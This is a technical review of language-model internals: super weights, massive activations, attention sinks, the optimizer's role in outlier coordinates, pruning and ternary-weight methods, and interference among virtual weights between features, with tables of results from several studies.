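Some of the shape comes from the method. Consider one feature that does not overlap with any other and has a true strength $a$. The autoencoder minimizes $(a-f)^2+\lambda f$, and the solution is

$$f=\max\left(a-\frac{\lambda}{2},\,0\right).$$

With $\lambda=1$, the penalty turns true strengths of 0.4, 1 and 3 into learned strengths of 0, 0.5 and 2.5. It sets the weakest activations to zero and lowers all the others by the same amount, which exaggerates their relative differences. Here, the ratio between the two that remain grows from 3 to 5.

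In this simple case, the penalty lowers the learned strengths without creating a preferred value above zero. If the true strengths clustered at 3, the learned ones would cluster at 2.5, and a continuous range would stay continuous. The penalty also enlarges the spike at zero, so the large share of zeros in a feature's histogram is partly due to the chosen $\lambda$.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* replaces the penalty with a fixed number $k$ of active features per token. This avoids the constant reduction, but it sets a feature to zero whenever $k$ others are stronger, so the feature's cutoff varies from token to token.

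Liu and Han found that directions from independent component analysis, which has no sparsity penalty, often respond strongly across a group of related tokens, while sparse-autoencoder features more often respond at isolated positions. How rarely a feature seems to be active therefore depends on both the language model and the method used to find the feature.

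## Why are a few weights and activations extremely large?

Trained language models contain a few weights and activations that are far larger than expected from the rest of their distributions. In several models, setting one such weight to zero stops the model from writing coherent text. Yet models trained with a different optimizer, attention function or normalization can predict text about equally well with much smaller outliers. The evidence points to two overlapping causes. First, Adam and the learned normalization gains treat each coordinate separately, which favours outliers in particular coordinates. Second, attention heads use a large activation on the first token to add almost nothing to the residual stream.

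### Outlier dimensions, massive activations and super weights

An outlier dimension is a coordinate of the residual stream that takes unusually large values on many tokens. Tim Dettmers and colleagues drew attention to them in 2022, after finding values up to 20 times larger than in any other coordinate. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for them in a 200-million-weight model at Anthropic. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates exceeded 6 in magnitude at least once in a batch of 131,072 tokens.

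Massive activations also affect just a few coordinates, but they occur on only a few tokens, usually the first token of a text or a delimiter such as a full stop. The same model can have both. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-2 model with 1.4 billion weights in which the largest activation in a layer averaged about 57,000 on the first token and 7,000 on the others.

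A super weight is a single weight whose removal badly damages a model. A block's largest weight is typically 7 to 28 times the 99th percentile of weight magnitudes, but Ding found one in OLMo-1 that was 107 times that percentile, or about 275 standard deviations from zero if most weights follow a roughly Gaussian distribution. Ding calls all these outliers super weights, but their size does not show whether the models depend on them.

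### Deleting a single weight

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set one weight of Llama-7B to zero. This "super weight" is in the third layer's down matrix and connects one hidden neuron to one residual coordinate. For comparison, they kept the super weight and removed the 7,000 largest other weights, some of which were larger. In another test, they removed the super weight but restored the large activation it normally produces.

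| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy, seven tasks | LAMBADA accuracy | WikiText-2 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 73.5% | 5.67 |
| Super weight removed | 35.1% | 0.5% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other largest weights removed | 69.2% | 69.9% | 6.08 |
| Super weight removed, activation restored | 50.1% | 12.8% | 721 |

An average accuracy of 35% is close to what guessing would score, because most of the tasks are multiple choice. Guessing does not help on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, where accuracy fell almost to zero. Removing the 7,000 other weights raised perplexity by only 7%.

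Yu and colleagues estimate that restoring the activation recovers about 42% of the lost accuracy, but this may be too high. Two of the seven scores behind this estimate, for HellaSwag and Winogrande, match the unedited model's to two decimals, which suggests a copying error. On the other five, restoring the activation recovers about 31% of the lost accuracy, and it recovers only 10% of the change in the logarithm of perplexity. The super weight therefore does more than produce one large activation. One likely reason is that it also affects the same coordinate on every other token.

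Without the super weight, the model puts too much probability on very common tokens. Over 500 prompts, the probability of "the" roughly doubled, while the probability of a full stop rose fivefold and a comma tenfold. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81%, but with the super weight removed, the most likely next token was "the", at 9%.

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the removal test on five models, using coordinates they credit to Yu and colleagues, although the original paper's directory does not include one of the five, Llama-3-8B. WikiText-2 perplexity rose from 13 to about 48,000 in OLMo-1B and from 9.5 to about 3,500 in Phi-3-mini, and diverged to infinity in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. A model that can no longer write may still rank given answers fairly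 well. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose from 9.6 to 42,000, but its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-choice science questions, fell only from 73% to 61%.

In five other models, Subramanian and colleagues removed the two largest weights they found in the down matrices, and neither perplexity nor accuracy changed noticeably. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B are bigger than those in OLMo-1B, so this result is further evidence that size alone does not make a weight a super weight. The result is only weak evidence for their other conclusion, that some models have no super weights, because they did not use Yu and colleagues' method of searching for activation spikes on these five models. Llama-3.1-8B was unharmed while the closely related Llama-3-8B collapsed, which suggests that the search method caused the different results.

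Subramanian and colleagues also trained only the largest weights of OLMo-1B and froze the rest. Training the top 100 reduced ARC-Easy accuracy from 61% to 25%, the level of guessing, whereas training 4,096 random positions in the down matrices raised it to 64% in a single run. They conclude that important weights cannot be trained in isolation, because the rest of the layer cannot adjust to them. But if the top 100 include the model's two known super weights, changes to those two could explain the whole drop. Freezing those two and training the other 98 would test this.

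### From a large weight to a massive activation

If $h_k$ is the activation of hidden neuron $k$ and $W_{kj}$ is the weight from that neuron to residual coordinate $j$, the feed-forward block adds

$$y_j=\sum_k h_kW_{kj}$$

to the coordinate. When one neuron has both an unusually large activation and an unusually large outgoing weight, their product dominates the sum. Yu and colleagues use this to find super weights with a single prompt. A spike in the input to a down matrix identifies the neuron $k$, and a spike in the output identifies the coordinate $j$. Removing Llama-7B's super weight shrank the massive activation by 75%, so other weights supply the rest.

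"The Super Weight in Large Language Models" found three or fewer super weights in most of the models it examined, and no more than six in any of them. Its directory shows that a model's super weights usually write to the same coordinates. All four in OLMo-7B write to coordinate 269, although they are in layers as far apart as 1 and 24. The six in Phi-3-mini come from two neurons, which both write to the same three coordinates. Instruction tuning did not move the super weights in the models where the paper checked.

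A large outgoing weight does not explain why the neuron responds so strongly to so few tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked this out for Llama 2 7B, where the spike first appears in the same feed-forward block as the super weight. The neurons responsible have gate and up weights that point in nearly the same direction. On the tokens that spike, the SiLU function also leaves the gate value almost unchanged. Multiplying the gate value by the up value is then close to squaring one number. For a normalized input $x$ of length $\sqrt d$, the output at a spike coordinate is approximately

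$$y_j\approx\lambda_j\,(s\cdot x)^2=\lambda_j\,d\cos^2\theta ,$$

where $s$ is the trigger direction, $\theta$ is the angle between $s$ and $x$, and $\lambda_j$ sets the strength. For an input in a random direction, $\cos^2\theta$ averages $1/d$, so the output is about $\lambda_j$. An input that points exactly along $s$ gives $d\lambda_j$, which is 4,096 times as much in Llama 2 7B. All the spike coordinates share nearly the same trigger direction, so they spike together and in almost fixed proportions.

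The first token reaches this direction because it can attend only to itself, so the attention block applies the same linear map to it in every text. In the seven Llama and Qwen models that Sun and colleagues tested, at least 98% of vocabulary tokens produced a massive activation when placed first, but rarely when placed later. Delimiters can reach this direction in a similar way because they attend mostly to themselves in several early heads.

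A massive activation stays in the residual stream because each later block only adds its output to the stream, and that output is usually a hundredth to a thousandth of the activation's size. Near the end of the network, one or a few blocks cancel the activation by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that massive activations emerge abruptly in one layer, and adds that the affected vectors hardly change direction afterwards.

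A super weight is an efficient way to build a massive activation, but models can also build one in other ways. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-weight models from scratch on 100 billion tokens. In the standard design, the largest activation was 3,818. A version that used attention blocks instead of feed-forward blocks still reached 637 by accumulating the value over several layers.

### How an attention head does nothing

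A softmax makes each head's attention coefficients add up to 1, so the head has to add some mixture of the tokens' values to the residual stream even if no earlier token is relevant. It disturbs the stream least by putting nearly all its attention on a token whose contribution is small and predictable. A token that attracts attention in this way, regardless of its meaning, is called an attention sink.

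The first token suits this role because every later token can attend to it. Kaul and colleagues found that the first token received 52% of all attention in GPT-2 Medium.

The massive activation also makes the first token easy for an attention head to recognize. Suppose the token's residual vector has 4,096 coordinates, one equal to 1,000 and the rest about 1. The root mean square is 15.7, so RMSNorm turns the large coordinate into 64 and shrinks the others to about 0.06. The next block therefore receives almost the same vector whatever the first word was.

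The head multiplies this vector by its key matrix, so the key is almost the same in every text. Training can then make the head's queries have a large dot product with that key. In a text of 100 tokens, the first token receives 99% of the attention if its score exceeds each of the others by 9.2. The first token's value vector is also nearly constant, and if the value matrix makes it small, the head adds almost nothing when it attends to that token. When a relevant token has a higher score than the first token, the head attends to the relevant token instead.

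Kaul and colleagues tested whether the softmax causes attention sinks by changing its denominator:

$$a_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{1+\sum_i e^{s_i}},$$

where $s_j$ is the score of token $j$. They call this function softmax-1. It acts like an ordinary softmax with one extra token that has a score of zero and contributes nothing. If all 100 scores are −10, the coefficients add up to less than 0.5%, so the head can ignore the whole text. In otherwise identical GPT-2 models, the first token's share of all attention dropped from 46% to 4%, with no loss of performance.

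In a model trained so that the first ten tokens could all attend to one another, the fifth token became the attention sink. This supports the idea that the first token is usually the sink because all the others can attend to it. Removing the position encodings weakened the sink but did not eliminate it.

### Growth and decline during Pythia's training

Conjecture tracked the largest residual-stream values of several Pythia models on text from their training data. At every model size, these values rose quickly early in training, peaked and then slowly declined. Larger models had larger outliers, which peaked later and declined less. The outliers formed by the second or third block, stayed about level and dropped in the last few blocks. This pattern across blocks matches the build-up and cancellation that Sun and colleagues later traced in Llama and Qwen.

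Gradients had much lighter tails than activations, so Conjecture inferred that the outliers had built up over many training steps, not in a few very large updates.

Weight decay may help explain the later decline in the largest activations. In Sun and colleagues' 7B model, the largest activation was 12,275 without weight decay and 3,818 with it. With weight decay and twice as much training text, it fell to 1,848. But the largest weights don't necessarily shrink when activations do. Ding found that the largest weight in Pythia-70M grew from about 1.0 at step 5,000 to 1.2 at the end of training.

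Attention sinks did not weaken along with the activations. When Sun and colleagues doubled the training text, the share of heads with a sink rose from 46% to 63%. This is possible because, after normalization, the exact size of a massive activation has little effect on the attention heads. In the earlier example, raising the spike from 2,000 to 4,000 changes its normalized value only from 63.97 to 63.99.

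### Does the residual stream have preferred coordinates?

In principle, the coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary. If every residual vector were rotated, and the matrices that read from and write to the stream were rotated to match, the model would compute the same function. The one small exception is that per-coordinate normalization gains depend on the axes. Without preferred coordinates, a large feature should spread over all of them instead of appearing as an outlier in one.

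Elhage and colleagues turned this into a test based on kurtosis, taken over all the coordinates of a single token. The coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space look like draws from a Gaussian, and so do those of a sum of features in random directions, so the kurtosis should be 3. If one of 1,280 coordinates instead has the value 20 and the others are Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the kurtosis is about 74, and a random rotation brings it back to about 3. A kurtosis above 3 is therefore a sign of preferred coordinates, though a value of 3 does not rule them out, because many dense features could give the same result.

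In Anthropic's 200-million-weight model, the kurtosis of the activations was far above 3. When Elhage and colleagues randomly rotated the same activations, the kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3, as the argument implies. They then tested two possible causes besides the optimizer.

They first tested layer normalization by training a model with a version that uses one gain for all coordinates and does not subtract the mean, so rotating the stream does not affect it. The outliers remained and were slightly more extreme.

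The other possible cause was rounding. Computers add large and small numbers imprecisely, so a model might benefit from keeping them in separate coordinates. But rotating the finished model barely changed its loss. The researchers also trained two models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks. One used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different rotation for each read and write. Both performed as well as the original, and their residual streams had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3. A model therefore doesn't need outliers in individual stream coordinates to predict text well.

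The model with one shared rotation still had heavy tails in the coordinates its blocks used for computation, while the model with separate rotations had only small tails. The layers seem to jointly produce outliers when they share the same axes.

This left the optimizer as the most likely cause. Because Adam rescales each weight's update separately, its steps depend on the choice of axes. A steady gradient of (3, 1) produces a step of about (1, 1), which points in a different direction. If the axes are rotated so that the same gradient becomes (3.16, 0), the step is (1, 0), which keeps the gradient's direction. Ordinary gradient descent takes the same step with either set of axes. Elhage and colleagues did not train with another optimizer, and they presented Adam's role as likely but unproven.

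### Changing the optimizer

Kaul and colleagues compared optimizers on GPT-2 models with 130 million weights, using softmax-1 and a single normalization gain. The activations had a kurtosis of 140 with Adam and 70 with RMSProp, both of which rescale each weight's gradient separately. With ordinary gradient descent the kurtosis was 3 to 5, but those models needed eight times as many steps to converge well.

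OrthoAdam is an optimizer designed to keep Adam's speed without its dependence on the axes. It rotates each gradient by a fixed random matrix, calculates Adam's update and rotates the result back. With OrthoAdam, the kurtosis was 3.0 and the perplexity was 26.8, compared with a perplexity of 26.6 for Adam.

This result depended on the other two changes. Going back to the ordinary softmax while keeping OrthoAdam raised the kurtosis to 323. With softmax-1 and a separate normalization gain for each coordinate, it was 381. Per-coordinate gains can therefore produce preferred coordinates even when the optimizer does not. The earlier Anthropic result is compatible with this, because Adam alone was enough to produce outliers in a model with a single gain.

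Kaul and colleagues measured the first token separately in longer runs. All the models in the next table have 130 million weights and a single gain in each normalization layer.

| Architecture and change | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, softmax and Adam | 515 | 142 | 22.9 |
| GPT-2, softmax-1 | 175 | 144 | 22.7 |
| GPT-2, OrthoAdam | 446 | 20 | 23.1 |
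| GPT-2, both changes | 10 | 7 | 22.8 |
| Llama-style, softmax and Adam | 435 | 170 | 17.4 |
| Llama-style, softmax-1 | 208 | 181 | 17.2 |
| Llama-style, OrthoAdam | 436 | 170 | 17.4 |
| Llama-style, both changes | 4 | 7 | 17.3 |

In GPT-2, softmax-1 mainly reduces the massive activation on the first token, while OrthoAdam mainly reduces the outlier dimensions on the other tokens. Kaul and colleagues conclude that attention sinks and outlier activations are unrelated problems. The Llama-style results fit this conclusion less well, because OrthoAdam had no effect there until the researchers also changed the softmax. The effects of the optimizer and the attention function can therefore interact.

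Token frequency is another proposed cause. Puccetti and colleagues linked it to the outlier dimensions of BERT-sized models in 2022, according to Sun and colleagues' review of earlier research. Frequency cannot be the whole cause, because GPT-2 models trained on the same text with ordinary gradient descent had almost no outliers. It also does little to explain massive activations on the first token, since almost any vocabulary item can trigger them there. But unequal frequencies could influence which coordinates Adam enlarges. Training on artificial text in which all tokens are equally common would help test this.

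### Can massive activations and attention sinks be separated?

Massive activations and attention sinks usually occur at the same tokens, and the mechanism above shows how one can support the other. Sun and colleagues tested whether each can occur without the other by changing one part of their 7B model at a time. The sink ratio in the table measures how many heads concentrate their attention on a sink token.

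| Change to the 7B model | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Same, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh in place of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate for each head, based on the current token's state | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
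| Gate for each head, independent of the input | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Loss counted only from position 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Loss counted only from position 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

Attention sinks can survive without massive activations. Normalizing each block's output prevents the block from adding an enormous value to the residual stream, but it barely changes the share of heads with a sink. DynamicTanh squeezes each coordinate separately into a limited range, so one large coordinate cannot shrink all the others. In a model that uses DynamicTanh, the first token still becomes a sink through some mechanism that does not require a massive activation.

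The gating results support the idea that heads need a way to do nothing. A gate multiplies a head's output by a learned number, which can be close to zero. When the gate depends on the current token's internal state, the sinks and spikes nearly disappear. A gate that ignores the input leaves most sinks in place, because it can't switch a head off just for the tokens where the head has nothing to add.

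Massive activations can also exist with few sinks. When the training loss excludes early positions, the sink ratio falls sharply, while the largest activation becomes eight to ten times larger. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help heads focus on nearby text, since attention on the first token leaves less for other distant tokens. The growth in the largest activation is harder to explain, but it may occur because the first token's own prediction no longer counts toward the loss, so training does less to keep that token's activations small.

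Attention sinks also depend on how many dimensions a head has for separating the first token's key from the others. With 32 heads, reducing each head from 128 to 8 dimensions lowered the sink ratio from 46% to 4%, but it also worsened perplexity from 10.1 to 11.3.

### Which extremes does a model need?

A trained model can depend on an extreme value that a differently trained model would never develop. Llama-7B depends on its super weight because its later layers were trained with the activation that weight produces. Sun and colleagues' gated model also had 7 billion weights and predicted text equally well, but its largest activation was only 186. They did not search it for super weights, but the result shows that a model of this size can perform well without a massive activation of the kind a super weight creates.

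A similar dependence may exist in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many feed-forward blocks, called experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of experts are pivotal in many openly available models of this kind.

Most large weights matter far less. Removing 7,000 of them from Llama-7B lowered average accuracy by less than one percentage point. Outlier dimensions also seem unnecessary. In GPT-2 models of up to 1.4 billion weights, combining OrthoAdam, softmax-1 and a single gain nearly eliminated them without raising perplexity. Similar evidence suggests that models can do without attention sinks, but it comes mostly from perplexity, which may not reveal problems with long documents or difficult reasoning.

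Extreme values make a model harder to compress accurately. Simple four-bit quantization divides the range between the smallest and largest weight into 15 equal steps. If one weight is 28 times the 99th percentile, each step is about twice the 99th percentile, and nearly all the other weights round to one or two values. Using separate ranges for different parts of a matrix limits this loss of precision to the part that contains the outlier.

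Kaul and colleagues measured this effect in their 1.4-billion-weight models. Storing the weights in four bits raised the standard model's perplexity from 13.4 to 3,578, but the model with OrthoAdam and softmax-1 rose only from 13.3 to 13.6. For models that already have extremes, Yu and colleagues keep the super weights at full precision and clip the other large weights, which lets simple rounding work with much larger groups of weights.

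## Do the many small weights do any work?

Language models generally depend on their small weights, which make up most of a bell-shaped distribution. Deleting the smaller half of the weights in Llama 3.1 8B raises its perplexity from 5.8 to 151. Deleting half of the weights does much less damage if they are chosen by the inputs they multiply as well as by their size. Training can also produce capable models whose weights take only three values or are nearly all zero, but this does not show that an ordinary model can do without its small weights.

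### How small weights add up

Suppose a neuron has one weight of 1 and 4,000 weights of 0.01. If every input is 1, the large weight adds 1 to the neuron's output and the small weights together add 40. If half of the small weights were −0.01 and the inputs to those weights were −1, the small weights would still add 40. Their sum is large because the weights are aligned with the input, so their contributions have the same sign.

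If the inputs are +1 or −1 at random, most of the contributions cancel. The typical total from the small weights is then $0.01\sqrt{4000}\approx 0.63$, which is less than the large weight adds. But a little alignment is enough to reverse this. If the contributions have an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their total is

$$0.01^2\,(4000+4000\times 3999\,\rho)\approx 0.4+1600\,\rho .$$

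At $\rho=0.01$, the typical total is about 4. The histogram of the weights is the same in all of these cases.

A weight's effect on the output also depends on the size of its input. In the earlier example of a massive activation, normalization left one coordinate at 64 and the others near 0.06. A weight of 0.01 on the large coordinate adds 0.64 to the output, while a weight of 1 on an ordinary coordinate adds about 0.06.

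Small weights matter collectively even without any alignment. The smaller half of the weights in a Gaussian matrix holds about 7% of its squared norm. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, deleting that half changes each output by about 27% of its typical size, which is the square root of that share. Deleting the smallest 65% changes it by about 41%. A language model has dozens of layers, and the errors in each one carry into the next.

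Small weights are more likely to be unimportant when they belong to the same neuron, as in the suppressed Qwen channels.

### Removing weights from a trained model

Pruning sets some of a trained model's weights to zero, and sparsity is the share of weights that are zero. The simplest method, magnitude pruning, removes the weights closest to zero. *The Sparsity Whisperer* (Kong, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) compares magnitude pruning with two methods that also use a sample of text.

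The first, Wanda, scores each weight by multiplying its magnitude by the size of its input over the sample. The score is $\lvert W_{ij}\rvert\,\lVert X_j\rVert_2$, where $X_j$ lists the values of input $j$. This equals the size of the change in neuron $i$'s output over the sample if that weight alone were set to zero.

The second, SparseGPT, also adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the ones it removes. Its score is

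$$\frac{W_{ij}^2}{\left[(H+\lambda I)^{-1}\right]_{jj}}, \qquad H=XX^\top ,$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. If the inputs are uncorrelated, this is essentially the square of Wanda's score. If two inputs have equal size and a correlation of 0.9, the score of a weight on either one falls to about a fifth of that, because the weight on the other input can take over most of its work.

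The table shows perplexity on WikiText-2 after pruning without retraining. Each method removed the same share of weights from every matrix except the embedding and unembedding.

| Model | Intact | 50% removed: magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT | 65% removed: magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 3.1 | 5.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 13.7 | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.8 | 151 | 8.8 | 7.8 | 33,929 | 36.5 | 14.5 |
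| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.6 | 17.9 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 8,332 | 9.8 | 7.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.3 | 40.3 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 11,215 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 6.5 | 245 | 8.6 | 8.2 | 1,620,449 | 16.6 | 12.8 |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 5.3 | 40.1 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 140,586 | 9.9 | 8.4 |

A weight's size is therefore a poor guide to its importance, and its size combined with its input is a much better one. Removing half of the weights still lowers performance. On six benchmarks, the average score of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 61.5 to 53.2 with SparseGPT, 50.8 with Wanda and 38.7 with magnitude pruning. Guessing would score roughly 32. The 70B model lost about 5 points with SparseGPT. Kong and colleagues did not test removing fewer than half of the weights, so their results do not show how many could be removed without lowering the scores.

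Wanda and SparseGPT took their sample from the WikiText-2 training set, which probably improves their results on the WikiText-2 test set. The 405B model's original perplexity of 1.34 is so low that the model had probably memorized much of the test text, so some of the damage from pruning may be lost memorization.

Magnitude pruning harmed Llama 3.1 70B far more than Llama 2 70B. The newer model was trained on much more text, which may have left it with fewer redundant weights, but the two models also differ in other ways.

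The damage grows quickly beyond 50% sparsity. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* gives perplexities for LLaMA-2-7B at five sparsity levels, and the next table shows those for one of its two test sets.

| Weights removed | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16.0 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| 60% | 1,920 | 10.8 | 10.2 |
| 70% | 50,000 | 77.1 | 27.8 |
| 80% | 110,000 | 2,226 | 119 |
| 90% | 48,000 | 6,477 | 1,369 |

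LLaMA-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a perplexity of 50,000 is worse than giving every token the same probability. These figures come from *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026).

#### Telling similar inputs apart

Earlier research had identified a small group of feed-forward neurons that give very different outputs for similar inputs and are unusually sensitive to pruning. Kong and colleagues therefore designed pruning methods that try to preserve the differences between a neuron's outputs as well as the outputs themselves.

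One of these methods finds, for each neuron, the pairs of inputs whose outputs differ most relative to the distance between the inputs. It then scores each weight by multiplying its magnitude by the average difference in its input within those pairs. For Llama 3.1 8B at 65% sparsity, using this score instead of Wanda's in the gate and up matrices lowered perplexity from 36.5 to 30.1. A similar change to SparseGPT lowered it from 14.5 to 13.1. These gains suggest that some of the smaller weights help the model make fine distinctions, although most of the damage from pruning remained.

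#### Letting the other weights adapt

Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Frontier*, argue that the collapse beyond 50% or 60% comes from the pruning methods, which prune each layer separately to keep its output close to the original. Small errors build up from layer to layer, and earlier layers can't adjust to changes in later ones.

Their method, ELSA, instead optimizes the whole model to predict text. It keeps two copies of the weights, one of them sparse. The other trains as usual, while a penalty pulls it toward the sparse copy. At intervals, ELSA rebuilds the sparse copy by keeping the weights whose removal would matter most, which it estimates from their size and recent squared gradients. The two copies gradually converge.

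At 90% sparsity, ELSA's perplexity for LLaMA-2-7B was 7.8 times lower than the best earlier method's. Lee and colleagues say that models can reach almost 90% sparsity "without significant performance degradation". That is too generous, because LLaMA-2-13B had a perplexity of 27.8 at 90% sparsity, more than three times what Wanda achieves at 50% on either test set in *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely*.

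ELSA's results show that a much smaller set of weights can preserve much of the model's performance if those weights are allowed to adjust. They don't show that 90% of the original weights had no effect, because the surviving weights changed during the optimization and could have compensated for the ones removed.

### Models with three weight values

Ternary models offer a way to test whether the exact value of each weight matters. They restrict each weight in their main matrices to −1, 0 or 1, multiplied by a scale shared across the matrix. In their 2024 Spectra project, Kaushal and colleagues trained such models with up to 3.9 billion weights on 300 billion tokens.

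During training, each weight also has an ordinary floating-point value, called its latent weight. For every forward pass, the software sets the scale $\gamma$ to the mean magnitude of the latent weights and rounds:

$$\widehat W_{ij}=\gamma\,\mathrm{round}\!\left(\min\!\left(\max\!\left(\frac{W_{ij}}{\gamma},-1\right),1\right)\right).$$

The gradient then updates the latent weight as if the rounding had not happened. For example, if $\gamma$ is 0.02, a latent weight of 0.0095 rounds to zero. After 20 updates of 0.00005 it reaches 0.0105, and the model uses 0.02 instead.

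The largest ternary model took up 5.9 times less space than an ordinary model with the same number of weights and matched it on the project's benchmarks, but had a higher perplexity on web text. The embedding and unembedding kept their ordinary precision, so not every weight was limited to three values.

Later work supports the general result and adds some conditions. *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (2026) summarizes two studies from 2025. Spectra 1.1 found that ternary models gain more from extra training data than from extra weights. ParetoQ, which covered models of up to 8 billion weights, found that spending about 90% of the training budget at full precision and then switching to low precision worked better than training at low precision from the start. Models with two bits or fewer per weight also needed more text before they stopped improving.

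Finely graded weight values thus seem to help a model reach a good solution during training, even if the finished model can do without them. *Lost in the bf16 Cast* (2026) reports a related problem in which exporting a ternary model can reverse most of the changes it learned at a low learning rate. The export rounds the latent weights to bfloat16, which can easily erase a small step that moved a weight across the threshold between two of the three ternary values.

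None of this implies that the weights of ordinary models already cluster at three values. If they did, rounding them to three values would change them very little. For Gaussian weights, the Spectra rule produces an error equal to 26% of the squared norm, and even the best choice of three values produces an error of 19%. Deleting the smaller half of the weights produces an error of only 7%.

Kaushal and colleagues gave another reason to expect large models to need fewer bits per weight. They sorted weights into a fixed number of bins and found that the entropy of the bin counts tended to fall as models grew. But if the bins cover the full range of weights, a few outliers widen every bin, so most weights fall into the central ones. The entropy would then fall even if the rest of the distribution kept the same shape.

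The number of zeros in a ternary model depends on both the rounding rule and the latent weights. Under the Spectra rule, 31% of Gaussian weights and 39% of Laplace weights would round to zero. *TernaryLM* (2026) reports that in a model with 132 million weights, 60% to 62% of the weights are zero in the middle layers and 45% to 55% in the layers near the input and output. Either the model's rule rounds more weights to zero or its latent weights are more concentrated near zero than a Laplace distribution, and a histogram of the latent weights would show which.

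### Connections between features

The weights discussed so far are the stored entries of a matrix. A single entry often has no clear meaning, because a neuron can help represent several features. Interpretability researchers therefore also study virtual weights, which describe the direct connection from one feature to another.

If feature $a$ writes the vector $d_a$ to the residual stream and feature $b$ responds to the direction $e_b$, the virtual weight between them is

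$$V_{ab}=\langle d_a,e_b\rangle .$$

The model does not store this number. It follows from the matrices that write to and read from the stream.

Superposition makes some of these connections unavoidable. Suppose 4,096 features share a stream with 256 coordinates. Their directions cannot all be perpendicular, and two random directions of length 1 typically have a dot product of about 0.06, positive or negative. Among 4,096 such products, the largest should be around 0.23. With so few coordinates, a feature can have a fairly strong connection to something unrelated. Interference weights are virtual weights of this kind that are irrelevant to the model's behaviour or make it worse.

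#### Anthropic's one-layer model

In an earlier study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic researchers found that many virtual weights went unused over millions of tokens, because the two features they connected were never active together. The researchers suspected interference but did not test for it. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) tested for it directly in a one-layer transformer small enough to examine in detail.

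The model has 2.9 million weights, a residual width of 256 and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It has no normalization layers, so each path between features is a fixed product of matrices. The researchers replaced the feed-forward block with a transcoder, a separate network that predicts the block's output through 4,096 features that are easier to interpret. They kept the transcoder's remaining error as a correction. Writing out every connection between tokens, positions, features and output scores produced about 331 million virtual weights.

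They then measured two properties of a virtual weight. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. For a connection of strength $w$ to the score of token $j$, it is approximately

$$\tfrac12\,w^2\,E\!\left[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\right],$$

where $s$ is the activation of the source and $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to token $j$. The first part resembles Wanda's score, since it combines the size of the weight with the size of its input. The factor $p_j(1-p_j)$ adds whether the output is in play at all. With $s=1$, a connection of strength 2 to a token with a probability of 30% scores 0.42. A connection of strength 4 to a token with a probability of 0.001% scores only 0.00008.

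A virtual weight's helpfulness is how much the loss rises, on average, when the researchers remove that weight. A negative value means the weight makes predictions worse.

In one example, the model has to finish the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" after the token "IN". The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" leads to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight is harmful whenever it has an effect, but other paths counteract it so strongly that it is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When the researchers sorted the weights by effectiveness, "T" came first and the correct "E" second.

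The virtual weights from "IN" look roughly Gaussian, but their effectiveness varies by ten orders of magnitude. The typical weight is about 10,000 times less effective than the strongest. Weights with a roughly Gaussian distribution can therefore differ enormously in how much they do.

Large virtual weights are misleading only in some cases. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest ones lead to fragments of Chinese characters and are helpful. But for a feature that responds to the ends of French words, the largest lead to Arabic script and are ineffective or harmful. A third feature responds to line breaks in computer code and has strong connections from token positions, but an opposite contribution through attention nearly cancels them. Looking at only one of these paths would suggest that position is important to this feature.

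#### How many connections matter?

Turner and colleagues removed virtual weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective. Removing 45% raised the loss by only 0.00015 nats (the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms). Removing 70% raised it by 0.011, equivalent to a 1% rise in perplexity, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Removing the smallest virtual weights first instead raised the loss more at every level.

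The remaining 15% is still about 50 million connections, about 17 times the number of weights the model stores. Keeping only 1% of all connections, roughly the original number of weights, severely reduced performance.

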